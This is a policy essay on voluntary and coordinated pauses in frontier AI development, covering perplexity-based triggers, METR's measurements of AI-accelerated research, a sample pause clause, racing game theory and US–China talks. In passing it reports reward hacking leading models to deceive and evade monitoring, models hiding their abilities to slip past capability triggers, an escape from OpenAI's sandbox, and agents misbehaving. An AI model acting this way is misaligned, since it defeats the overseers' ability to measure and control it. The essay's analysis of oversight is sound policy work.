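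A cynic can find plenty of support in this record. Anthropic missed a testing deadline, then gave itself longer. It narrowed a security standard just before the standard first applied. It dropped its duty to pause when competition had become fierce and its models were close to a new threshold. It changed the rule openly each time and could say it was following its policy, so counting broken promises would make the record look much better than it is. But Anthropic may have learned, as it says, that the old rules were badly designed, and outsiders can't easily tell this explanation from the cynical one.

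Yet the promises do seem to have changed what the companies do. Anthropic believes that its old policy forced it to develop safeguards it would otherwise have postponed, and it kept them after the rewrite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for any clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, but Altman's quick adoption of embedded evaluators is consistent with his account. It is harder to know how much of this would have happened without the promises, since customers also want models that are secure and don't misbehave.

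Companies have kept promises that took staff time and money and caused some embarrassment, but they have dropped or left unused the ones that could have made them fall behind their rivals. OpenAI's two halts come closest to an exception, and their importance depends on how long they lasted. On this evidence, voluntary promises are useful for tests, reports and access, but not reliable enough for a pause of several years. Companies have had little chance to show whether they would keep a promise to pause if their rivals had made the same one, because no such agreement has existed.

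## What should start a pause and what should end it

Companies that agreed to pause together would still have to decide what starts the pause and what ends it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure for deciding both. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks that the measure would miss much of what makes models capable.

### What a good trigger needs

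A trigger for a pause has to go off early enough for developers to stop before the danger arrives. It should go off at the same level of capability for every developer, or one company could have to stop while a rival with a better model carried on. It should also be hard to game, because a developer near the threshold has a lot to gain by staying officially below it.

A date is the easiest trigger to agree on, and nobody can fake it. But it isn't tied to what AI models can do. If AGI has a 24% chance of arriving each year, a pause due to start in three years has a 56% chance of starting too late. If the yearly chance is 2%, the pause will probably start decades early.

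Training compute, the amount of computing that goes into building a model, is a better candidate. A developer can work it out before training begins, and it means the same thing at every company. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the same amount of computing produces more capability every year. If better algorithms triple its effect annually, as older estimates suggest, then after three years a developer can build a model the threshold was meant to stop with one twenty-seventh of the computing. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold and guess by how much.

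Tests of capability measure something closer to the danger, but they become less informative as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, and a pause set to start at 95% would never have started. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role they have in conditional commitments.

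The choice of models to test also matters. Anthropic tests whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. A trigger set at 60% that covered only released models would have missed the highest-scoring one. The drop between the two Mythos models suggests that a difference of a few points may not mean much.

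The last candidate is the share of AI research that AI does. It bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, and it could give a warning before a model was dangerous in any other way. But the developer holds nearly all the records, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

### Perplexity and the proposal of November 2026

Pachocki would base the trigger mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model sees "I" and gives "really" a 20% chance of coming next. It then gives "like" a 50% chance and "chocolate" a 10% chance. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

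(1.609 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 3 = 1.535

Perplexity is e^1.535, or about 4.6, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely words. Lower is better for both perplexity and log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss". A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The company has scored GPT-3.5 and every model since on samples of its own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next piece of code a 37% chance. The model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a 47% chance. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68,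 which corresponds to a chance of about 50%.

These look like small steps, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. If so, the score tracks general progress regardless of how much of the research AI does. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought this approach was much better than a limit on compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

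Under Pachocki's rule, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He didn't say where the first one should be or who would decide that developers had reached the milestone.

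The score could also give very little warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Suppose the danger begins at 0.70 and developers need three months to stop. A limit just below 0.706 would have given them that long at the old rate, but would give them about two weeks at the new one. To have three months at the new rate, they would need to set the limit at 0.74.

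The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In 2026 it could have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research and used its spare computing power within a few months. This would explain the steep fall without any help from AI, and the curve would flatten once OpenAI had caught up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a sudden change in one score as proof of an emergency.

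### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The most damaging problem with relying on loss is that it measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, which teaches it skills such as writing working programs and solving scientific problems. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, including scores on Anthropic's capability index.

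| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The index combines many tests into one score by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. It has its own weakness as a trigger because most of the tests are internal to Anthropic, so nobody outside the company could check that o1 scored 142.5. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index that Anthropic based it on.

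Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. It covers 19 downloadable reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the public index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. That is 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

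The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers can game the number, for example by changing how they organize training or format the test. Ivanov mentions the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise. A developer could also make a model look weaker in subtler ways that barely reduce its useful ability.

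Even an honestly measured score can mislead. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a 90% chance in one sentence and a 30% chance in another, where it gives a wrong word a higher chance. A second model gives the correct word 51% both times. The first has the better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.65 against 0.67, but the second gets both words right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the more accurate model doesn't always have the better perplexity. This probably matters little when comparing models made years apart, but more when a developer is just short of a limit.

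The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be "a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may find a way to earn them without doing what its developers wanted. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) connects this to a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods. That would add to an overhang.

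#### Comparing one developer with another

Kaplan also says that Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. David Manheim found another reason on the day the proposal appeared. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), he explains that models read text in pieces called tokens, and that Anthropic's models cut each word into many more of them. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model seems far closer to the limit.

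OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that this was easy to adjust for. Ivanov did so, and one could simply divide the total by the number of characters. Private test code is a bigger obstacle, since companies have good reasons not to share it. An outside body could write new code and test every company's models on it, but it would need access to versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely give.

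Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply mostly to using perplexity alone. Kaplan would combine several measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies. These measures would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But they would be harder to turn into one limit, because companies would have to agree on what to do when one measure was alarming and the others were not.

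Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman opposed any limit based on a model's capabilities, because unused improvements in algorithms would still build up and a thief could use them all at once. He preferred to cap computing power or require a delay before deployment. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was insufficient, though he thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives.

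### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes all three. The first is the hardest to measure. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

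Surveying employees doesn't work well either. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on one such survey, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate the work. A trigger that waited for full automation could therefore come too late.

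METR then tried measuring results. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They found that Anthropic's models had climbed the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing to accelerate in the next year.

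Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Most of the test tasks also had clear answers, which may not be typical of research.

This uncertainty matters because Anthropic has a threshold at almost exactly this point. Its policy since July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told potential investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Both views are reasonable given an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic gets to choose between them.

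Anthropic may have missed an earlier threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR published this in November, nearly four months later. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic had by then made about eight months' worth of progress at the old rate.

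Outsiders also couldn't check METR's work properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from helping other developers, which is a fair concern. But a rival is unlikely to agree to stop because of evidence it can't see, so a trigger of this kind needs a judge whom both companies trust to examine the evidence for them. The judge's job will also get harder, since METR's latest tests show that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming more difficult to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

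### How a pause ends

A fixed term is clear, but its drafters have to guess how long the safety work will take. If the work is equally likely to take any length of time from one to five years, a two-year pause would have a 75% chance of ending too soon. A five-year pause would always be long enough, but developers would wait an average of two years after the work was done.

A safety milestone avoids the guess if people can say what would count as reaching it. Pachocki's example isn't specific enough yet, because a company could build a successor to today's monitors and declare the milestone met even if the new monitor was no better. Under a stricter version, outsiders would design sabotage attempts and count how many the monitor caught. A monitor that missed 1% of attempts would have only a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, so 300 catches without a miss would be fairly good evidence that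 it misses fewer than 1%.

It would be good evidence only about the kinds of sabotage the outsiders had thought of. Stein-Perlman, like Barnett in 2023, doubts that anyone knows how to show that resuming is safe. If they are right, developers would never reach a strict milestone, and any milestone they can reach might end the pause too early.

Voters can consider things that no test covers, such as whether the public accepts the risk. But they may end a pause while the danger remains, because they notice the medicines they aren't getting and can't see a catastrophe that didn't happen. After a frightening incident, they may instead extend the pause no matter how good the safety evidence has become.

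Automatic expiry forces somebody to reconsider a pause, but if they can't agree, the default outcome stands, as it has for the whaling ban. Suppose that each year there is a 40% chance of a majority for continuing a pause, a 20% chance of a majority for ending it, and a 40% chance of deadlock. If the pause expires unless renewed, it has a 3% chance of lasting through four annual votes. If it continues unless repealed, the chance is 41%, even though opinions are the same. People who want a pause of several years should therefore avoid annual renewal, and people who fear a permanent one should want a renewal vote at some point.

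#### Who has to prove it

Much the same is true of the burden of proof, which settles what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose experts give even odds that a new system is dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, and this system passes. The chance that it is dangerous is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17%

The pause continues if the developer has to show that the chance of danger is below 5%, but it ends if supporters of the pause have to show that the system is probably dangerous. Passing a second, independent test would lower the chance to about 4% and end the pause under either rule. But a system that deliberately fooled the first test might fool the second in the same way, in which case the second result would add almost no evidence of safety.

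The developer should at first bear the burden of proving that it is safe to end a pause. It has the models, the records and the money, and as METR found at Anthropic, outsiders may not be free to publish the evidence even after they have seen it. An unnecessary extra year does less harm than releasing a system that nobody can recall, unless the pause is holding up something very valuable. But since proving safety may be impossible, after a set time those who want the pause to continue should have to persuade a legislature to extend it. Supporters of an open-ended pause will dislike this, because the pause could end before anyone has shown that ending it is safe.

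### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report. It covers one developer in one country.

1. Every month, including during training, an independent panel tests the developer's most capable models, released or not. The trigger is met if a model completes half the AI research projects in the panel's secret collection, if it evades the developer's monitoring in more than 5 of 100 trials, or if the developer's models have improved twice as fast over the past year as they did in 2024.
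2. Within three days, the developer stops training more capable models, by pretraining or reinforcement learning, and stops using its newest model for AI research. It may keep serving customers with models already on sale, and may do safety research that the panel approves.
3. The panel has five members, whom the developer can neither pay nor dismiss. It may see all the developer's records. Within 45 days it confirms the stop by majority vote, or the stop lapses. Days on which the developer withholds records don't count.
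4. A confirmed stop ends when the developer shows the panel that its monitoring caught 300 out of 300 attempts at sabotage designed by outsiders. If it hasn't done so within two years, the stop ends unless the legislature votes to extend it, by at most a year at a time.

The clause leaves perplexity out of the trigger, though a sudden fall in perplexity would be a good reason for the panel to test more often. The outside judge is the largest difference from what OpenAI has offered. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, wrote that its September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but The Rupture Brief notes that neither they nor Pachocki proposed an outside body to check such a halt.

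#### A false alarm

Suppose the developer has neglected pretraining for two years and then catches up, as gw thinks OpenAI did. Its models improve twice as fast as in 2024, so it has to stop, although AI did not cause the speedup. The panel finds the real cause in the records and lets the stop lapse. The developer has lost at most 45 days, which is annoying but bearable unless its lead was only six months, since it could then have lost up to a quarter of that lead.

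False alarms will be fairly common, because any one of the three conditions is enough to start a pause. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 27%. At 45 days each, the developer would lose about 12 days a year on average. Requiring all three conditions would make false alarms very rare, but then no pause would start if even one test missed the danger.

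The panel could also confirm a stop by mistake. The developer could then end the stop early by passing the sabotage test, but if it couldn't pass, the stop would last two years.

#### A missed danger

Suppose a model is dangerous, and the three conditions miss such models 40%, 30% and 50% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 6% of the time. But a model that hides its abilities could get past both of the first two. If there is a 20% chance that the model is hiding its abilities, and the third condition still has a 50% chance of missing it, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 15%.

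The third condition is harder for the model to fool because it depends on how fast the developer's models actually improve, but it responds slowly. If progress suddenly tripled from its 2024 rate, the average over the past year would take six months to reach double that rate. Averaging over three months instead would cut the delay to six weeks, but ordinary ups and downs would cause many more false alarms.

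One fix is to let four of the five panel members order a 45-day stop even if no condition has been met. They could then act on an incident like September's escape from OpenAI's sandbox, which a monthly test might not have predicted. The developer would reasonably object that it could no longer tell in advance what would stop it. It would also complain that its competitors hadn't signed any commitment.

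## Pausing when rivals may not

A developer six months ahead of its rivals can pause alone for six months before they catch up, or work at half speed for a year. Either way, it gains six months for safety work. After that, a company that has made no commitments will be building the most capable systems. Pausing alone can still be worthwhile, depending on how dangerous a race would be and whether rivals slow down in response.

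### Two developers and one choice

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. Two developers each decide whether to pause or to race to AGI. Winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. If both pause, they finish the safety work and share the benefits, which is worth 60 to each. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect

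0.7 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 5

A developer that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. It is under less pressure, so suppose the risk of catastrophe is only 10%. Its expected score is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points, while the expected score of the developer that paused is −10.

Each side gets 60 points if both pause and 5 if both race, but neither will pause, because racing is better whatever the other does. If the other side pauses, racing brings 80 instead of 60, and if the other side races, it brings 5 instead of −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause needs enforcement. Breaking the promise while the other side keeps it gains 20 points, so the expected penalty has to be more than 20.

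If a lone racer faces a 25% risk, racing alone is worth only 50, so a developer that is sure the other will pause wants to pause too, even without a threat. It has to be fairly sure, because pausing alone would leave it with −25. The last column of the table shows how likely the other side must be to pause for a developer to pause as well.

| Risk when one races alone | Value of racing alone | Value of pausing alone | Confidence needed to pause |
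|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | −10 | No confidence is enough |
| 20% | 60 | −20 | Complete certainty |
| 25% | 50 | −25 | 75% |
| 30% | 40 | −30 | 64% |

At 20%, racing alone is worth exactly as much as pausing together. Below that, the two sides need penalties, but above it each needs only good evidence that the other has stopped, which inspectors could provide without any power to punish.

The outcome depends on how high each developer believes the risk is. If one developer puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at 25%, the first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Convincing the first developer that the danger is real would then help as much as a penalty.

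A developer should sometimes pause even if it knows the other won't. Suppose a developer racing alone faces a 10% risk, but competition between two would raise it to 45%. If the other races, racing too would be worth −17.5 points and stepping aside −10. But the developer that races alone would get 80 points, so each would wait for the other to give way.

### Why races make developers careless

The example assumes the risks, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk competing teams would choose to take. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

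Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

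s = μ/(en)

Teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster when μ = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as raising its ability from the lowest level to the highest.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
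|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here. But an extra team can make the race safer when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

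Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know their own or their rivals' abilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts them to stay ahead. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, its AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would make it completely safe.

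This finding is awkward for anyone who wants developers to publish how capable their AI systems are, since rivals would also learn from the figures how close the race is. But the model assumes that teams race only once and can't make agreements. Real developers would need to know something about each other before they could agree to stop, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The finding supports showing the figures to a neutral judge more than it supports hiding them from everyone.

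### Promises that wait for enough signatures

A developer can avoid pausing alone by signing a commitment that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Many treaties have such a participation threshold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of those chemicals.

The economist Scott Barrett studied these thresholds in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and earlier work. No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so Barrett looked for stable treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

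Suppose there are five developers. A developer loses 10 points by pausing, but each pause gives all five developers 4 points. A developer that pauses alone loses 6 points overall. If three pause, each of them gains 3 × 4 − 10 = 2 points.

Without a threshold, nobody signs, because signing loses a developer 6 points whatever the others do. With a threshold of three, the first developer to sign loses nothing while it waits for others. Once two have signed, a third gains 2 points by bringing the agreement into force. The remaining two stay out because they each get 12 points without joining and would get only 6 if they joined.

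A threshold of five looks better because everyone would gain 10 points, but the developers may not keep to it. If the fifth refuses to join, the other four would still gain 6 points each by going ahead without it, so they will be tempted to lower the threshold. The fifth expects this and so has a good reason to hold out for 16 points. Barrett concluded that such treaties often stay small just when cooperation would achieve the most.

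The Montreal Protocol dealt with holdouts by restricting trade with them. In the example, any penalty above 6 points would make all five developers join. Without such a penalty, a high threshold can keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force after 30 years because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

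A pause in building AGI probably needs a high participation threshold, because a single developer that carries on could defeat it. The agreement therefore has to name the parties that must join instead of requiring a set number of signatures.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps, each involving more parties, though he doesn't insist on the order. Anthropic took the first step alone by letting in outside evaluators, whom Amodei considers the key to checking any later promise about pace. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

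Until China joins, the second step can add only as much time as the democracies' lead over Chinese projects, as Amodei has argued. Lifland accepts this limit. He expects the safety work to take many years and says the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

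A lead of some months would run out long before negotiators finished a full treaty, so the United States would have to judge early whether China was going to cooperate. It could look for a simpler sign of cooperation, such as a matching temporary halt, which is how the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 began.

### How far ahead the United States is

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research at a few months but thinks computing power matters more. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. More computing power doesn't speed up every part of research, so the American lab might do research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good.

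These two figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, the American lab could halve the computing power it uses for research and still work about a third faster than the Chinese one. Parrack adds that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

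The American lead in chips is a stronger argument for pacing than for a pause. Extra chips let a lab do good research on a reduced budget, but a lab that has stopped research can use them only to run the models it already has. The advantage also shrinks if China puts all its chips into one project. The American total would be nine times what that project had, but if four American labs shared it equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much.

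Anthropic has described two possible futures for 2028. In the first, according to The Decoder, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months after closing loopholes in its controls on chip exports and cloud computing and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese labs nearly catch up. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Anthropic would profit from weaker competitors. But they explain why Amodei wants both export controls and a slowdown, since a lead of 12 to 24 months would cover the extra year or two he hopes to spend on safety.

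Export controls may also make China more hostile, and in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader's safety depends on both its lead and the enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 has a 50% chance of success. If export controls lengthen its lead to 0.3 and raise enmity to 0.5, that chance rises to 60%. If they lengthen the lead by the same amount but raise enmity to 0.8, it falls to about 38%.

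#### How much China copies

Chinese labs get some of their progress by copying American ones. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower progress in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

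Suppose American developers are six months ahead and drop to half speed. If China keeps going at full speed, it catches up in 12 months, and the Americans have gained six months of extra time. If China drops to three-quarters of its speed because it has less to copy, it catches up in 24 months, and the Americans gain a year.

*America First*, a Substack post, speculates that coordination among American labs might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, and much faster. Nobody knows how much foreign releases depend on the public abilities of American models. The post suggests measuring this for each release, which would be well worth doing before anyone slowed down. The benefit of coordinating only American labs would probably fade during a long slowdown, because a country that copies can also learn to do more of its own research.

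### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If the United States stopped for several years and China didn't, China would almost certainly catch up.

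But hardly anyone is asking for that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that even PauseAI, which it considers the most extreme group of this kind, mainly wants an international treaty that China would also sign. It estimates that more ordinary safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with America's tenfold advantage in computing power. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would probably slow American companies more than that, though it would still be far from a pause.

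Parrack doubts that going as fast as possible gets a country to AGI sooner. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has warned more than 100 organizations about misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace had prevented some of this, it might not have slowed OpenAI much overall. That depends on whether OpenAI would have used the extra time to fix its security, which nobody can know.

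Parrack's better argument is that a slowdown could make the American lead more durable than it is now, if the labs used the time to improve security. If China can steal a finished model, the United States can lose its lead overnight, and the labs are not on track to keep out a foreign state.

Other critics question how much the race matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AGI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

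Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to technology companies that promoted it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The companies' interest in promoting the idea is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't mean that China isn't competing.

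### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

China's commerce ministry reacted to Amodei's September essay as though it were American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator interviewed by the state-run Global Times, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to deny it chips and widen the American lead, which is a fair description of the plan. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader likewise thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

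Chinese leaders have acknowledged some of AI's dangers. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may therefore object more to the terms it is offered than to the idea of restraint.

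Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The payoff example can show why. Suppose a joint pause preserves the leader's advantage and is worth 70 to the leader and 50 to the follower. If a lone racer faces a 22% risk, racing alone is worth 56, so the follower breaks the pause even though the leader keeps to it.

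The leader could hand over 10 points, perhaps by selling chips or sharing the profits from new medicines, and both would then keep the agreement. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" instead. In the example, a threat would be just enough if it made racing worth 6 points less. A threat that works lets the leader give up less, but threats also increase hostility, and a follower that expects to be throttled anyway has no reason to sign.

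#### The incident hotline

The US and China have so far agreed only to talk. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi visited Washington that week. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that on 25 September the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue.

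The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, the U.S.-China channel for AI incidents was still only a plan. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both sides to go further and discuss how to moderate the speed of development.

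A hotline could help with a later pause, even though it wouldn't slow anyone down itself, because each government would hear about the other's accidents. If those accidents persuaded both governments that racing alone carries a 25% risk rather than a 10% risk, a pause would need much less enforcement. But a government might hide its worst accidents, because reporting them would reveal its weaknesses and what it was working on.

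#### Amodei's December offer

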